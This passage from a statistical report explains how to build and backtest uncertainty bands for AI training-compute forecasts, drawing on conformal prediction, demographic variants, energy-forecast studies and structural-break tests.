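All four methods summarise past growth. Conformal prediction uses the past errors of a forecasting method instead, and the method can be anything from a trend line to an expert's guess. In the basic version, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call split conformal prediction, the analyst

1. uses part of the data to build the forecasting method;
2. applies it to the rest of the data and records the size of each error;
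3. sorts the n errors and, for an interval with probability 1 − α, takes the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up;
4. adds that error to the new forecast and subtracts it to get the two limits.

For instance, growth averages 5.4x over the first five years of the invented series. As a forecast for each of the next five years, 5.4x is wrong by factors of 1.8, 3.6, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.7. For an 80% interval, the analyst ranks these errors from smallest to largest and uses the one at position 0.8 × (5 + 1) = 4.8, rounded up to 5, which is 3.6. Dividing and multiplying 5.4x by 3.6 gives an interval of 1.5x to 20x for the following year.

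The guarantee comes from the same rank argument as before. If the new error is exchangeable with the old ones, it is equally likely to take any rank among them. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, put the coverage between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), however poor the forecasting method is. A poor method produces a wide interval, as in this example. According to *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023), the lower limit is exact for any sample size and requires only exchangeability.

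A 90% interval from the same five errors would need the sixth-smallest error, which doesn't exist. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026) follows the usual convention for this case and makes the interval infinite. A 90% interval that extends the same distance above and below the forecast needs at least nine errors. Setting separate upper and lower limits, each with a 5% chance of a miss, takes 19, as in the rank argument.

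The errors have to come from years that were not used to build the forecast. Fitting a line to all ten years brings it close to those points, so its distances from them are usually smaller than its errors on new data.

For AI compute, the difficulty is that there are few past forecast errors to use. Wang and Girolimetto tested their software on electricity price forecasts issued every few minutes in five Australian regions, where errors accumulate quickly. Overall coverage was generally close to the stated level, although it varied over time. A three-year forecast of training compute yields its first error after three years and at most one more each year after that. Errors from one-year forecasts can't fill the gap because errors at different horizons can differ substantially in size, as *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) notes. Exchangeability is also doubtful for any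 series that changes over time, and researchers have developed adaptive versions of the method that widen the interval after misses.

Elsewhere in AI research, samples are large enough for the method to be practical. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) fit formulas that predict a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, from its size and training data. They refit each formula to 200 bootstrap samples to see how much its accuracy varies, and they propose using conformal prediction to estimate the uncertainty of the predicted loss.

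### 10th and 90th percentiles, or 25th and 75th

The analyst must also decide how far apart to set the low and high rates. In the invented series, the 25th and 75th percentiles are 2.6x and 5.7x under R's default and 2.4x and 6.4x under the (n + 1) rule. The two rules' results differ much less at these percentiles than at the 10th and 90th.

The inner percentiles are also less sensitive to a single extreme year. If the fastest year's growth had been 20x instead of 12x, the 90th percentile under the (n + 1) rule would rise from 11.5x to 18x, while the 75th would stay the same. This matters for AI compute because the fastest year's figure may depend on one model whose training compute is uncertain by a factor of three or more.

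However, a range from the 25th to the 75th percentile leaves out about half of all years by design. It is reasonable for showing an ordinary year, but a utility that built only for growth within it should expect to be wrong about half the time. Decisions that depend on avoiding shortages or idle plant need the outer percentiles, even though they are hard to estimate well from a short record. The prediction interval for yearly growth is a sensible cross-check because it uses every year to estimate the tails. If it differs greatly from the percentile range, the outer rates depend heavily on either the assumption of a normal distribution or one or two extreme years.

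With fewer than nine comparable years, the rank argument alone cannot justify an 80% probability for any range between past values. An analyst can still publish the 25th and 75th percentiles if the chart labels them as the middle half of past growth. Alternatively, the analyst can show the slowest and fastest years on record with the probability from the rank formula, which is 75% for seven years.

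## Turning growth rates into paths over several years

Analysts usually turn low, central and high growth rates into paths by applying each rate every year. In the invented series, R's default rule gave 10th and 90th percentiles of 1.9x and 8.3x for yearly growth. Over five years, these rates compound to 28-fold growth on the low path and 40,000-fold growth on the high path, while the central path grows about 1,000-fold.

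The high path repeats a 90th-percentile year, with growth of 8.3x, five times. If the years are independent, the chance that all five are at least that fast is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Compute could also grow 40,000-fold with a mix of faster and slower years, such as a 12x year that makes up for a slower one. Counting every combination, the chance is still only about one in 200 if yearly log growth is independent and normally distributed. The low path is about as unlikely. The high path is at the 90th percentile only if fast years reliably follow fast years.

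### How errors add up

Compute after h years depends on the sum of the yearly log growth rates, x₁ to x_h:

log C(h) = log C(0) + x₁ + x₂ + … + x_h

Suppose each x is a fixed long-run average μ plus a random shock e with variance s². The analyst doesn't know μ, so the forecast uses x̄, the average of n past years. The forecast is then wrong by

h(μ − x̄) + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_h)

The forecast error has two parts. The first is the error in the average growth rate, which recurs every year, and the second is the sum of future shocks. Farmer and Lafond split forecast errors for technology costs in the same way.

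The average of n independent years has variance s²/n. Repeating its error h times multiplies the variance by h², which gives s²h²/n. The future shocks partly cancel, so their variances add to s²h and their combined standard deviation grows only with the square root of h. Future shocks are also independent of the past years behind x̄, so the variance of the whole error is

s²h²/n + s²h = s²(h + h²/n)

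Farmer and Lafond derived this formula for costs that follow a random walk with drift, in which every shock permanently changes the level. Using the same percentile growth rate every year instead repeats one year's deviation h times, so the variance is s²h².

The table applies these formulas to the invented series, with n = 10 and s = 0.276 in base-10 logarithms. In the last three rows, the 10th and 90th percentiles are 1.28 standard deviations below and above the central path.

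| Source of uncertainty | Variance after h years | Growth over five years, 10th to 90th percentile | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly percentile rates held constant | about s²h² | 28-fold to 40,000-fold | 1,400 |
| Average rate only | s²h²/n | 280-fold to 3,700-fold | 13 |
| Independent yearly shocks only | s²h | 160-fold to 6,300-fold | 38 |
| Yearly shocks and an uncertain average | s²(h + h²/n) | 110-fold to 9,500-fold | 87 |

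The last row gives the best estimate if the years are independent. Its range is still slightly too narrow, because s is also estimated from only ten years of data. Replacing 1.28 with 1.38, the multiplier from Student's t distribution, widens the range to between 91-fold and 11,000-fold.

Future shocks account for two thirds of the variance in the last row. Uncertainty about the average growth rate contributes a share of h/(n + h), which reaches half only when the forecast is as long as the record. A band that shows only uncertainty about the average therefore omits most of the variance over the first few years.

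The probability that the constant-rate band contains the outcome also changes over time. Under the assumptions of the last row, it is about 72% after one year and 96% after five. Constant rates of about 2.6x and 6.2x a year would match the last row's range in year five, but the band would be too narrow in year one, when the same model gives a range of 1.7x to 9.4x. On a logarithmic chart, a band for independent shocks widens quickly at first and then more slowly, so two straight lines can't reproduce it.

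### When fast years follow fast years

The shocks may not be independent. A developer that commits money to several years of construction may raise growth in each of them. If neighbouring years have correlation ρ, years two apart ρ², and so on, the variance of the shocks becomes

s²[h + 2((h − 1)ρ + (h − 2)ρ² + … + ρ^(h−1))]

This is s²h when ρ = 0 and s²h² when ρ = 1. The table below shows the effect of ρ on the invented series over five years, leaving out uncertainty about the average.

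| Correlation between neighbouring years | Growth over five years, 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 250-fold to 4,200-fold |
| 0 | 160-fold to 6,300-fold |
| 0.5 | 67-fold to 15,000-fold |
| 0.9 | 24-fold to 44,000-fold |
| 1 | 17-fold to 60,000-fold |

The correlation must be about 0.9 to produce a range like the constant-rate band's 28-fold to 40,000-fold. The range in the last row is wider than that band because the normal distribution puts the 10th and 90th percentiles of yearly growth further apart than R's default rule does.

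Correlation also moves the central path. The invented series ended with a 2x year. If ρ is 0.5, half of that year's shortfall should carry over into the next year, a quarter into the year after, and so on. Expected growth would be 2.8x in the first year and 3.4x in the second. The five-year central path would fall from about 1,000-fold to 520-fold. An analyst who accounts for correlation when setting the width of the band but not the central path is being inconsistent.

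Ten years of data are too few to establish the correlation between growth rates in neighbouring years. In the invented series, the estimate is −0.17 with a standard error of about 0.3, which is compatible with anything from a strong negative correlation to a moderate positive one. For AI compute, measurement error can also hide real persistence, because overestimating one model's compute makes growth look too fast in that year and too slow in the next.

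Farmer and Lafond faced the same difficulty with short cost records, so they assumed one pattern of correlation for all technologies. In their model, each year's change includes a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. A θ of 0.63 best matched their forecast errors, which implies a correlation of about 0.45 between neighbouring years and none between years further apart. Squared errors were then about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Their formula, applied to the invented series, widens the range that allows for shocks and an uncertain average from 110–9,500 to about 56–19,000, which is still narrower than the constant-rate band.

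### Why the central path is a median

Suppose compute is equally likely to grow 2x or 8x each year. After two years the possible results are 4x, 16x, 16x and 64x. The median is 16x, but the mean is 25x because the highest result is so far above the others. Averaging the logarithms of the two growth rates gives 4x a year, which compounds to the median over two years.

The gap between mean and median growth widens with time. If the growth factor for each of the next five years is drawn independently from the ten in the invented series, mean growth over the period is 4.8⁵, or about 2,500-fold, while the median is about 1,000-fold. If outcomes are lognormal, adding uncertainty about the average growth rate raises the mean to roughly 4,700-fold, a level that fewer than one outcome in five would reach.

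Farmer and Lafond forecast medians, partly because a median doesn't require an estimate of the variance. They also note that when the average rate is uncertain, the mean grows without limit as the horizon lengthens, even for falling costs. The median suits a planner who wants a level that compute has an even chance of exceeding. Someone estimating average spending over all possible outcomes needs the mean, because rare, very large outcomes account for much of that average. Anyone who labels a chart's central path "expected compute" should therefore specify whether it is the median or the mean.

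### Where the paths start

Changing the starting level multiplies every path by the same factor at every date, so the whole band shifts up or down on a logarithmic chart. An error in the growth rate starts small and compounds. If one forecaster starts twice as high as another but assumes growth of 4x a year instead of 5x, the second forecaster's projection catches up after just over three years. Over one or two years, a disagreement about the starting level can therefore matter more than one about the growth rate.

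The analyst can start a projection from the latest record or from the current value of a fitted trend line. In the invented series, the trend line ends at twice the latest level, so starting from the line doubles every projected level.

This choice also affects the width of the band. Extending the trend line and its prediction interval by five years gives a central path of 2,400-fold from the latest level, with an 80% range of 860-fold to 6,800-fold. The range is narrow because the regression assumes that shocks do not accumulate. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk, which starts from the latest observation, gave more accurate forecasts on average than a fitted trend, especially at short horizons. That is a reason to start from the latest record by default. A fitted line is better when the latest figure is low for a known temporary reason, such as a delayed chip delivery. The latest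 figure can also be unusually high if an analyst starts just after one exceptionally large run has set a record.

Uncertainty in the starting estimate matters most in the early years. Suppose the latest figure has a 90% probability of being accurate to within a factor of three, Epoch AI's standard for a "confident" estimate. With that error included, the one-year range extends a factor of 3.4 either side of the centre, instead of 2.3. The five-year range becomes 93-fold to 11,000-fold, only slightly wider than the 110-fold to 9,500-fold in the table.

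### What demographers learned from high and low variants

Demographers have argued about constant deviations for decades because official population projections traditionally include a high and a low variant. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) still includes both. In its high scenario, women have on average 0.25 more births than in the medium scenario from 2024 to 2028, 0.4 more from 2029 to 2033, and 0.5 more from 2034 on, so fertility stays above the medium path every year. The low scenario subtracts the same amounts.

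The US National Research Council criticised this approach in *Beyond Six Billion* (2000). High and low variants generally assume that errors are perfectly correlated over time, which the council considered empirically false. In the United States, the range needed for long-run average fertility was only about 60% as wide as the range for single years, so a single range can't be right for both. The 60% figure still implies that errors persist considerably from year to year, since the range for a 25-year average would be only 20% as wide if the years were independent.

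In UN projections of world population published since 1960, the high–low range contained the outcome about half the time at horizons of 5 or 10 years, and almost always at 15 years or more. The National Research Council concluded that a range adequate for the long run is too narrow for short-term fluctuations.

Tuljapurkar, Lee and Li (2004), in *Random Scenario Forecasts Versus Stochastic Forecasts*, isolated the cause by simulating an imaginary population in two ways. In one, each simulated path moved smoothly from the current growth rate to a randomly chosen final rate. In the other, growth fluctuated, with some correlation from year to year. Both versions had the same mean and long-run variance of growth rates. The variance of population size grew with the square of time on the smooth paths, while on the fluctuating paths it rose quickly at first and then in proportion to time. The smooth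 paths therefore understated uncertainty in the early years, when they had barely moved apart.

Adding up countries' variants creates the same problem. The UN's high total for the world assumed high fertility in every country, although high outcomes in some countries would usually offset low ones in others. For 50-year projections of 13 large countries, the council calculated 95% intervals with a median width of 73% of the central forecast, compared with 31% for the UN's high–low ranges. For the world, the council's interval was 22% wide and the UN's range was 32% wide. The UN's ranges were thus too narrow for the countries and too wide for the world. An analyst who adds up the high compute paths of several AI developers would make the same mistake, unless the same chip supply or investment boom drives all of those paths.

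A constant deviation can still give a reasonable range for one quantity. Lee and Tuljapurkar (1994), in *Stochastic population forecasts for the United States*, built forecasts from fluctuating birth and death rates and found that their 95% intervals for total population were close to the US Census Bureau's high and low scenarios. But the same scenarios don't give a reasonable range for every quantity. The council pointed to Census projections for 2050 that ranged about 26% either way for the working-age population and 27% for the elderly, but only 3% for the ratio between them.

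People usually defend variants as illustrations. The United Nations describes its high and low scenarios as showing the effect of different assumptions, and publishes separate 80% and 95% prediction intervals based on 2,000 simulated paths for each country. The high scenario can show what would happen if fertility were half a birth higher and everything else stayed the same, without having a probability attached.

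In *How to Deal with Uncertainty in Population Forecasting?*, Lutz and Goldstein (2004) accepted this use. They advised people interested in uncertainty to choose either scenarios with no probability attached or a fully probabilistic forecast. They also reported the objection that exact intervals can suggest more knowledge than forecasters have, and recommended presenting them as indicative ranges that depend on the model. They criticized traditional variants because users could not tell what the high and low lines represented. Percentile labels on a compute band can mislead readers in the same way.

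### When constant rates make sense for AI

Constant rates are reasonable when the low and high rates describe lasting conditions. If developers can no longer lengthen training runs or devote a larger share of their chips to each run, growth could fall from 5x a year, the rate for frontier language models, to 2.5x a year, the rate for hardware, and stay there. Comparing paths at those two rates is useful because the same constraint would affect every year. Yearly shocks would still push outcomes above or below each path.

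An analyst can represent both kinds of uncertainty with

variance after h years = Bh² + Wh

where B is the variance of the possible long-run averages and W is the variance of single years around the average. The average matters more than the yearly shocks once h exceeds W/B. In the invented series that takes ten years if the past record is the only source of doubt about the average. But the future average may differ from the past one. If the analyst's doubt about it has a standard deviation of 0.15 in logarithms, or a factor of 1.4 either way, it takes only about three and a half years. A band of constant rates then captures most of the uncertainty at longer horizons, provided the low and high rates are percentiles of the possible averages and not of single years.

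The evidence for persistence in yearly AI growth is weaker. Spending plans that cover several years could produce it, but record-breaking runs arrive in jumps, and a year with a very large run may be followed by one with no new record. Farmer and Lafond's cost data show persistence, with positive estimates of θ for 35 of 45 technologies after they removed outliers. Some of that persistence may come from their use of yearly average costs, since averaging can create correlation between the yearly changes in a random walk. Compute records measured at the end of each year don't have that source of correlation.

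For a one-year projection, constant rates and independent shocks give the same band. For longer projections, it is safer to take the rates from periods of similar length. In the invented series, the 10th and 90th percentiles of three-year growth are 3.2x and 5.4x a year, which compound to 340-fold and 4,600-fold over five years. That range is probably too narrow because there are so few separate windows, but it does describe growth sustained over several years. If an analyst has reason to expect strong persistence but can't estimate it, the most informative chart would show both the independent-year band and the constant-rate band, each labelled with its assumption about correlation.

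## How often bands drawn from the past contain the outcome

The constant-rate band and the independent-year band give very different ranges for compute in five years, and only outcomes can show which is more accurate. Instead of waiting five years, a forecaster can backtest each band by making a forecast with only the data available at an earlier date and comparing it with what followed.

### Rolling backtests

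A rolling backtest repeats the exercise from many starting dates:

1. Pick a past date and set aside everything after it.
2. Build the band from the remaining data, with the same rule a forecaster would use today.
3. Compare the band with the outcome at each horizon of interest.
4. Move the date forward, usually by a year, and repeat until the data run out.

Suppose that, from year six of the invented series, each year's range runs from the slowest to the fastest growth in all earlier years. Growth in the first five years ranged from 2.5x to 12x. The sixth year's 3x falls inside that range, but the seventh year's 1.5x falls below it. The range then widens to 1.5x–12x and contains growth in each of the last three years, so coverage is four out of five. By the rank argument, ranges based on five to nine past years would be expected to contain an average of 3.7 outcomes out of five.

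### The interval score

Coverage alone favours wide bands. A forecaster who always predicted growth between 1x and 100x would have contained every year of the invented series and told planners almost nothing. The interval score corrects for this by adding a penalty for misses to the width of the interval:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the nearest limit, if it falls outside)

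Here l and u are the lower and upper limits, and α is the probability left outside the interval, so α is 0.2 for an 80% interval. Lower scores are better. It makes sense to measure compute in base-10 logarithms, so that a width of 1 is an order of magnitude.

The multiplier 2/α, which is 10 for an 80% interval, means that forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the limits they believe. Raising the upper limit slightly always widens the interval by that amount, but it reduces the penalty by ten times as much whenever the outcome lies above the limit. Raising the limit therefore improves the average score if outcomes exceed it more than one time in ten. So the best upper limit is the true 90th percentile, and by the same reasoning the best lower limit is the true 10th.

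The table scores three rules on the last five years of the invented series, treating each band as an 80% interval.

| Rule for next year's growth | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest to fastest past year | 4 of 5 | 0.81 | 1.26 |
| Second-slowest to second-fastest past year | 2 of 5 | 0.45 | 1.49 |
| Always 1x to 100x | 5 of 5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The middle rule has the narrowest bands, but its misses outweigh the benefit of the narrower width. Economists face the same trade-off between width and coverage. In *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022), one method reached its coverage only with very wide intervals, about 75% wider than those of the other methods for inflation. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) compares related methods on electricity demand in Ordos, China. The variant with the narrowest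 intervals generally had lower coverage, and an averaging variant had higher coverage but wider intervals.

### Many forecasts, few tests

A rolling backtest can produce many forecasts from a short record. For example, a backtest might use the largest training run to date at the end of each year from 2010 to 2025 and base each forecast on the previous five yearly growth factors. The first forecast would start at the end of 2015, and the backtest would produce 55 forecasts at horizons of one to ten years, but all 55 outcomes would depend on the same ten yearly growth factors.

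Six of the forecasts look five years ahead, but only two of them, for 2015–2020 and 2020–2025, cover separate years. Growth during 2020 affects five of the six, so one unusual year can make a method look bad in all five. A decade without unusual years can also make a poor method look reliable.

Two tests are too few to give much evidence about whether 80% intervals are accurate. If the tests are independent, both intervals will contain the outcome 64% of the time when true coverage is 80%, and 25% of the time when it is only 50%. To distinguish true coverage of 80% from 60%, a forecaster needs about 35 independent tests, allowing a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the difference. With five-year forecasts that don't overlap, that would take about 175 years.

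### A backtest from GPT-3

Even a single test needs an outcome that wasn't used to make the forecast, because a model's errors are usually smaller on the data used to fit it. Farmer and Lafond cite research showing that forecast intervals based on those smaller errors are too narrow. Epoch AI's 4x and 5x paths from GPT-3 have the same problem, so only models released after May 2024 can test them.

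Epoch AI also fitted growth rates to models released between 2010 and June 2020. The fitted rates were 3.2x a year for notable models (90% interval 2.7x to 3.8x) and 6.9x a year for frontier models (5.9x to 8.0x). The table below starts from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in late May 2020 and compounds these rates to the release dates of three later models.

| Growth rates used | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 |
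|---|---|---|---|
| Notable rate to frontier rate, 3.2x–6.9x | 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^27 |
| Interval for notable models, 2.7x–3.8x | 5 × 10^24 to 1 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Interval for frontier models, 5.9x–8.0x | 4 × 10^25 to 1 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^27 to 1 × 10^28 |
| Estimated training compute | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |

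The band between the two central rates contains all three estimates, but neither of the bands from the 90% confidence intervals contains any of them. Forecasts based only on the notable record would have been too low every time, and those based only on the frontier record would have been too high. A 90% interval for past average growth does not account for the possibility that the chosen record is unsuitable.

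The interval score ranks the bands in the same order. If all three are treated as 80% intervals, the average scores are 1.3 for the wide band, 2.7 for the notable interval and 5.7 for the frontier interval. The midpoint of the two central rates on a logarithmic scale is 4.7x a year. Growth at that rate from GPT-3 comes within about 10% of the estimate for GPT-4 but reaches 1.6 times the estimate for Grok 4. Actual growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 was about 4.3x a year.

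All three outcomes fell within their bands, but this is weak evidence because they lie on one growth path and share the growth from 2020 to 2023. GPT-4's estimated compute already exceeded the lower limit for Gemini Ultra's release date, so the record could not fall below the band. It could have risen above the band only if the compute used in the largest training run had grown more than tenfold in nine months. The Gemini Ultra result therefore adds almost no evidence beyond the GPT-4 result.

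The band also becomes very wide. Its upper limit is 9 times its lower limit at GPT-4's release, 15 times at Gemini Ultra's and about 50 times at Grok 4's. A planner in 2020 would have learned that the largest run of mid-2025 might use 400 to 20,000 times as much compute as GPT-3. That range justifies preparing for much larger runs, but it is too wide to determine how large a power connection to build.

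The band's limits are central growth rates from two different records, not percentiles, so there is no stated probability to compare with how often the band contains the outcome. The closest percentile-based band would use the yearly growth of the largest training run. Year-end figures from 2010 to 2019 give nine growth factors, just enough for an 80% range by the rank argument. But that argument assumes the years are exchangeable, which the slowdown around 2018 makes doubtful.

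A forecaster in June 2020 also could not have calculated these exact rates, because Epoch AI tripled its collection of compute estimates between its 2022 and 2024 studies and only adopted the running top ten as its definition of the frontier in 2024. A strict backtest would use the database and definitions from 2020.

The outcomes are also uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute is speculative, so the true value has only about a 40% chance of lying inside the wide band, assuming lognormal errors. Fields with longer histories and better measurements can offer firmer tests.

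### Costs of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond addressed the shortage of data by pooling many short records. For each of their 53 technologies, they took six years of costs, calculated the average yearly change, projected it forward and compared the result with every later year on record. They then moved the starting date forward a year and repeated the process. This gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less.

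Some technologies have far more erratic costs than others, so they divided each error by the volatility in the six years of data used for that forecast. This let them compare all the errors with a single predicted distribution. This is a broader test than checking coverage at one level, because if the whole distribution is right, intervals of any probability have the right coverage.

Because the forecasts overlap, the study repeated them on many simulated cost records with the same lengths, average trends and volatilities as the real ones. This showed how much the results should vary by chance. The real errors were consistent with a random walk in which neighbouring years are correlated, but clearly not with one in which years are independent.

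The forecasts also became more accurate as the researchers used more history, from 4 yearly changes up to 16, which supports using a long record when the process is stable. At long horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though the difference was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead.

The result looks better than a real forecaster could have managed, for two reasons. The researchers began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster partway through the record would not have known which to drop. The researchers also chose the strength of the correlation to match the errors they were testing, although a single parameter leaves little room to overfit more than 6,000 forecasts. They report that removing various parts of the data did not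 change the basic results.

Technologies in the data that improved faster also improved less steadily. Two curves fitted to this relationship, when extended to growth of 5x a year, imply that a typical year would differ from the average by a factor of 2.0 or 3.5. The factor in the invented series is 1.9. The estimate is rough, because 5x is far beyond the fastest technology in the data, DNA sequencing, whose costs fell by about 57% a year. It also assumes that a relationship found in costs applies to amounts of computation. Still, it is a reason to distrust a compute band that allows for little variation from year to year.

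### Energy projections and their ranges

Energy forecasters have extrapolated growth for much longer. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, describes a 1972 forecast that assumed US energy use would keep growing 3.6% a year, as it had for the previous two decades. The forecast for 2000 was 201 exajoules, but growth averaged about 1.2% a year and actual use was 105. Ashok Gadgil, a scientist at the laboratory, argued that trend projections discourage people from looking for the forces behind a trend, so forecasters cannot adjust when those forces change.

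Later forecasters published low and high cases around a central one, but the range between them was often too narrow. *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994) compared forecasts for more than 170 energy-producing and energy-consuming sectors of the US economy with actual outcomes. A normal distribution did not match the frequency of extreme errors. Triangular distributions did worse because they assign zero probability to anything beyond their limits.

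The low and high cases had no stated probability, so *Integrated Risk Analysis of Global Climate Change* (Shlyakhter, Valverde and Wilson, 1995) treats the distance from the central case to either one as one standard deviation. This assumes the forecasters thought the outcome had a 68% chance of falling inside the range. The paper describes the frequency of large errors with a parameter u, which is zero for a normal distribution. Measurements of physical constants gave a u of about 1, and US energy projections gave 3.4. With a u of 3.4, more than a third of outcomes should lie at least three standard deviations from the central case, compared with 0.3% for a normal distribution. The true record was worse, because the paper excludes errors of more than ten standard deviations.

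Shlyakhter and Kammen's *Uncertainties in Modeling Low Probability/High Consequence Events* uses the parameter u to calculate how much to widen forecasters' ranges. When u is 3, a 95% range has to be 4.1 times as wide as the forecasters made it.

Whether the forecasters were overconfident, and by how much, depends on the chance they gave the outcome of falling inside the range, assumed here to be 68%. If they gave it a 95% chance, they were even more overconfident than the figures suggest. If they meant only to illustrate different assumptions, they made no claim that could be wrong, though anyone who planned around the high and low cases would still have been unprepared for the outcome.

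Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, point out that the 1994 study did not check whether its own widened intervals had the right coverage. They ran that kind of test on the *Annual Energy Outlook*, the yearly projections of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). They built intervals for 18 quantities, such as oil prices and electricity sales, from data for 1985–2002, and tested them on the outlooks of 2003–2014. They compared four ways of putting a distribution around EIA's central projection:

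- a normal distribution with the standard deviation of past forecast errors;
- a normal distribution with the standard deviation of past changes in the quantity over the same number of years;
- the past errors themselves, shifted so that their median is zero;
- the past errors as they were, including any tendency to be too high or too low.

The researchers graded each distribution with the continuous ranked probability score. Like the interval score, it rewards accuracy and narrowness, but it applies to a whole distribution instead of two limits. The normal distribution based on past errors was best for 9 of the 18 quantities, the shifted errors for 4, the normal distribution based on past changes for 3, and the unshifted errors for 2. For every quantity, the best method was significantly better than the range of EIA's own scenarios, which on average contained only 14% of the outcomes.

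EIA's scenarios vary only a few assumptions and have no stated probability, but a reader who treated the highest and lowest as the likely limits would have been wrong about six times in seven.

Unshifted errors did poorly because they improve on the central projection only if forecasters keep erring in the same direction, and forecasters mostly did not. Correcting a compute projection because the last one was too low could easily make it worse.

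Repeating the latest value beat EIA's central projection for 10 of the 18 quantities, but the researchers attribute this to the decade tested, when several trends changed. A straight line through the previous seven years significantly beat the central projection for eight quantities, but the researchers had chosen seven years because it worked best in the test period. The outlooks also overlap, so the forecasts for 18 quantities over about a decade provide far fewer independent tests than their number suggests.

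Kaack and colleagues recommended that EIA publish the standard deviations of its forecast errors, and EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* includes a table of them. In one such EIA table, the standard deviation for carbon dioxide emissions rises from 0.019 at the shortest horizon to 0.094 at the eighth and 0.160 at the sixteenth. Between the eighth and sixteenth, the horizon roughly doubles and the standard deviation grows by a factor of 1.7. That factor would be about 1.4 if yearly shocks were independent and about 2 if the deviation were the same every year, so the errors are partly persistent.

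The same table also shows how little evidence there is at long horizons. For industrial energy use, the standard deviation rises to 0.108 and then falls to 0.069 at the longest horizon. A small sample is the more plausible explanation for the fall, since the outlook is unlikely to become more accurate further ahead. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) requires that intervals never narrow as the horizon lengthens, and averages neighbouring intervals when they would.

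### What carries over to AI compute

The energy results support building compute bands from measured variation instead of from the distance between a few scenarios. Kaack and colleagues' second method is probably the most useful starting point for compute, because few old compute forecasts exist and the method doesn't need them. It uses past changes over three years to set a three-year band, much like the multi-year windows described earlier. It was best for only a few quantities, but it was second best for eight others and often nearly as accurate as the method based on past errors.

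The correction factors for energy forecasts do not carry over to compute bands. Widening the 2020 band by a factor of 4.1 on a logarithmic scale would stretch its range for Grok 4's release from a factor of 50 to a factor of about ten million. The energy ranges were too narrow because forecasters varied only a few assumptions. The right correction for a compute band depends on how the analyst built it. The band can be too narrow if it relies on the confidence interval from one record, or too wide if it repeatedly compounds the growth of an extreme year.

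Farmer and Lafond's main advantage, a large pool of technologies, is also hard to reproduce. An analyst could pool the largest runs of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers, but these companies buy similar chips, draw on the same investors and respond to one another's releases. A chip shortage or a funding boom would affect them together, so ten developers would provide far fewer than ten independent tests. Pooling compute with older technologies would add independent cases, but the analyst would have to assume that the compute used in a few companies' record-breaking runs varies in the same way as the cost of polystyrene or solar panels.

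Energy statistics and most industrial costs also average over many producers, whereas the largest training run is a single project. The size of the largest run can stay the same for a year and then jump tenfold, and the developer may not disclose it. Nobody has documented a run larger than Grok 4, so a 2024 forecast for the end of 2026 may have no reliable outcome to score it against.

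## What happens to the bands when growth changes abruptly

A structural break is a date at which the level of a series or its growth rate changes abruptly. Bands built from past growth rely on future growth resembling past growth, so after a break they can stay too high or too low for years. Growth in training compute sped up around 2010 and slowed at the frontier around 2018. For the largest language models, it slowed around 2020.

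### Three changes in the growth of training compute

Before about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, or 1.5x a year. With the rise of deep learning, the doubling time fell to about six months, or 4x a year. Epoch AI places the change between 2010 and 2012. It prefers 2010 to the commonly used date of 2012, when the image classifier AlexNet appeared, because some earlier models already shared AlexNet's key features. Someone who projected the old rate from 2010 would have expected compute to grow 8-fold in five years, but at the new rate it grew about 1,000-fold.

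Growth among frontier models then slowed around 2018. Epoch AI estimates that it has since been 4.2x a year (3.6x to 4.9x), compared with 5.3x for the whole period from 2010 to May 2024. A 2023 analysis by Lohn, using a different definition of the frontier, had already found a slowdown after about 2017. One possible explanation is that early experiments used little of the available computing power, so developers could scale up quickly on small clusters of chips. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but if it is right, the faster growth before 2018 was a catch-up that developers could not repeat.

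Growth in the training compute of the ten largest language models slowed around mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest systems in other fields. A single trend line from June 2017 to May 2024 gives growth of 10x a year, but growth after mid-2020 was only about 5x a year. Over five years, projections based on these two rates would differ by a factor of about 30.

### How Epoch AI tested for breaks

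Epoch AI fitted four kinds of curve to each record:

- a simple exponential, which is one straight line on a logarithmic chart;
- a kinked exponential, made of two straight lines that meet at the break date;
- a discontinuous exponential, made of two lines that need not meet, so the level can jump as well;
- a hyperbolic curve, on which growth keeps speeding up and compute heads towards infinity at a finite date.

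A more flexible curve usually fits past data better even when there was no break. Epoch AI therefore compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters:

BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of models in the record, and L is the likelihood, a measure of how well the curve fits. A lower score is better. With the 333 notable models in the 2024 study, each extra parameter adds 5.8 points to the score, so it has to improve the fit enough to take off more than 5.8.

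The table shows the difference in BIC between each broken line and a single straight one. A negative figure favours a break.

| Record | Fit | Difference in BIC | Growth after break | Break date (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, without AlphaGo | Kinked | −20.9 | 4.2x | Jan 2018 (Oct 2016 to Aug 2019) |
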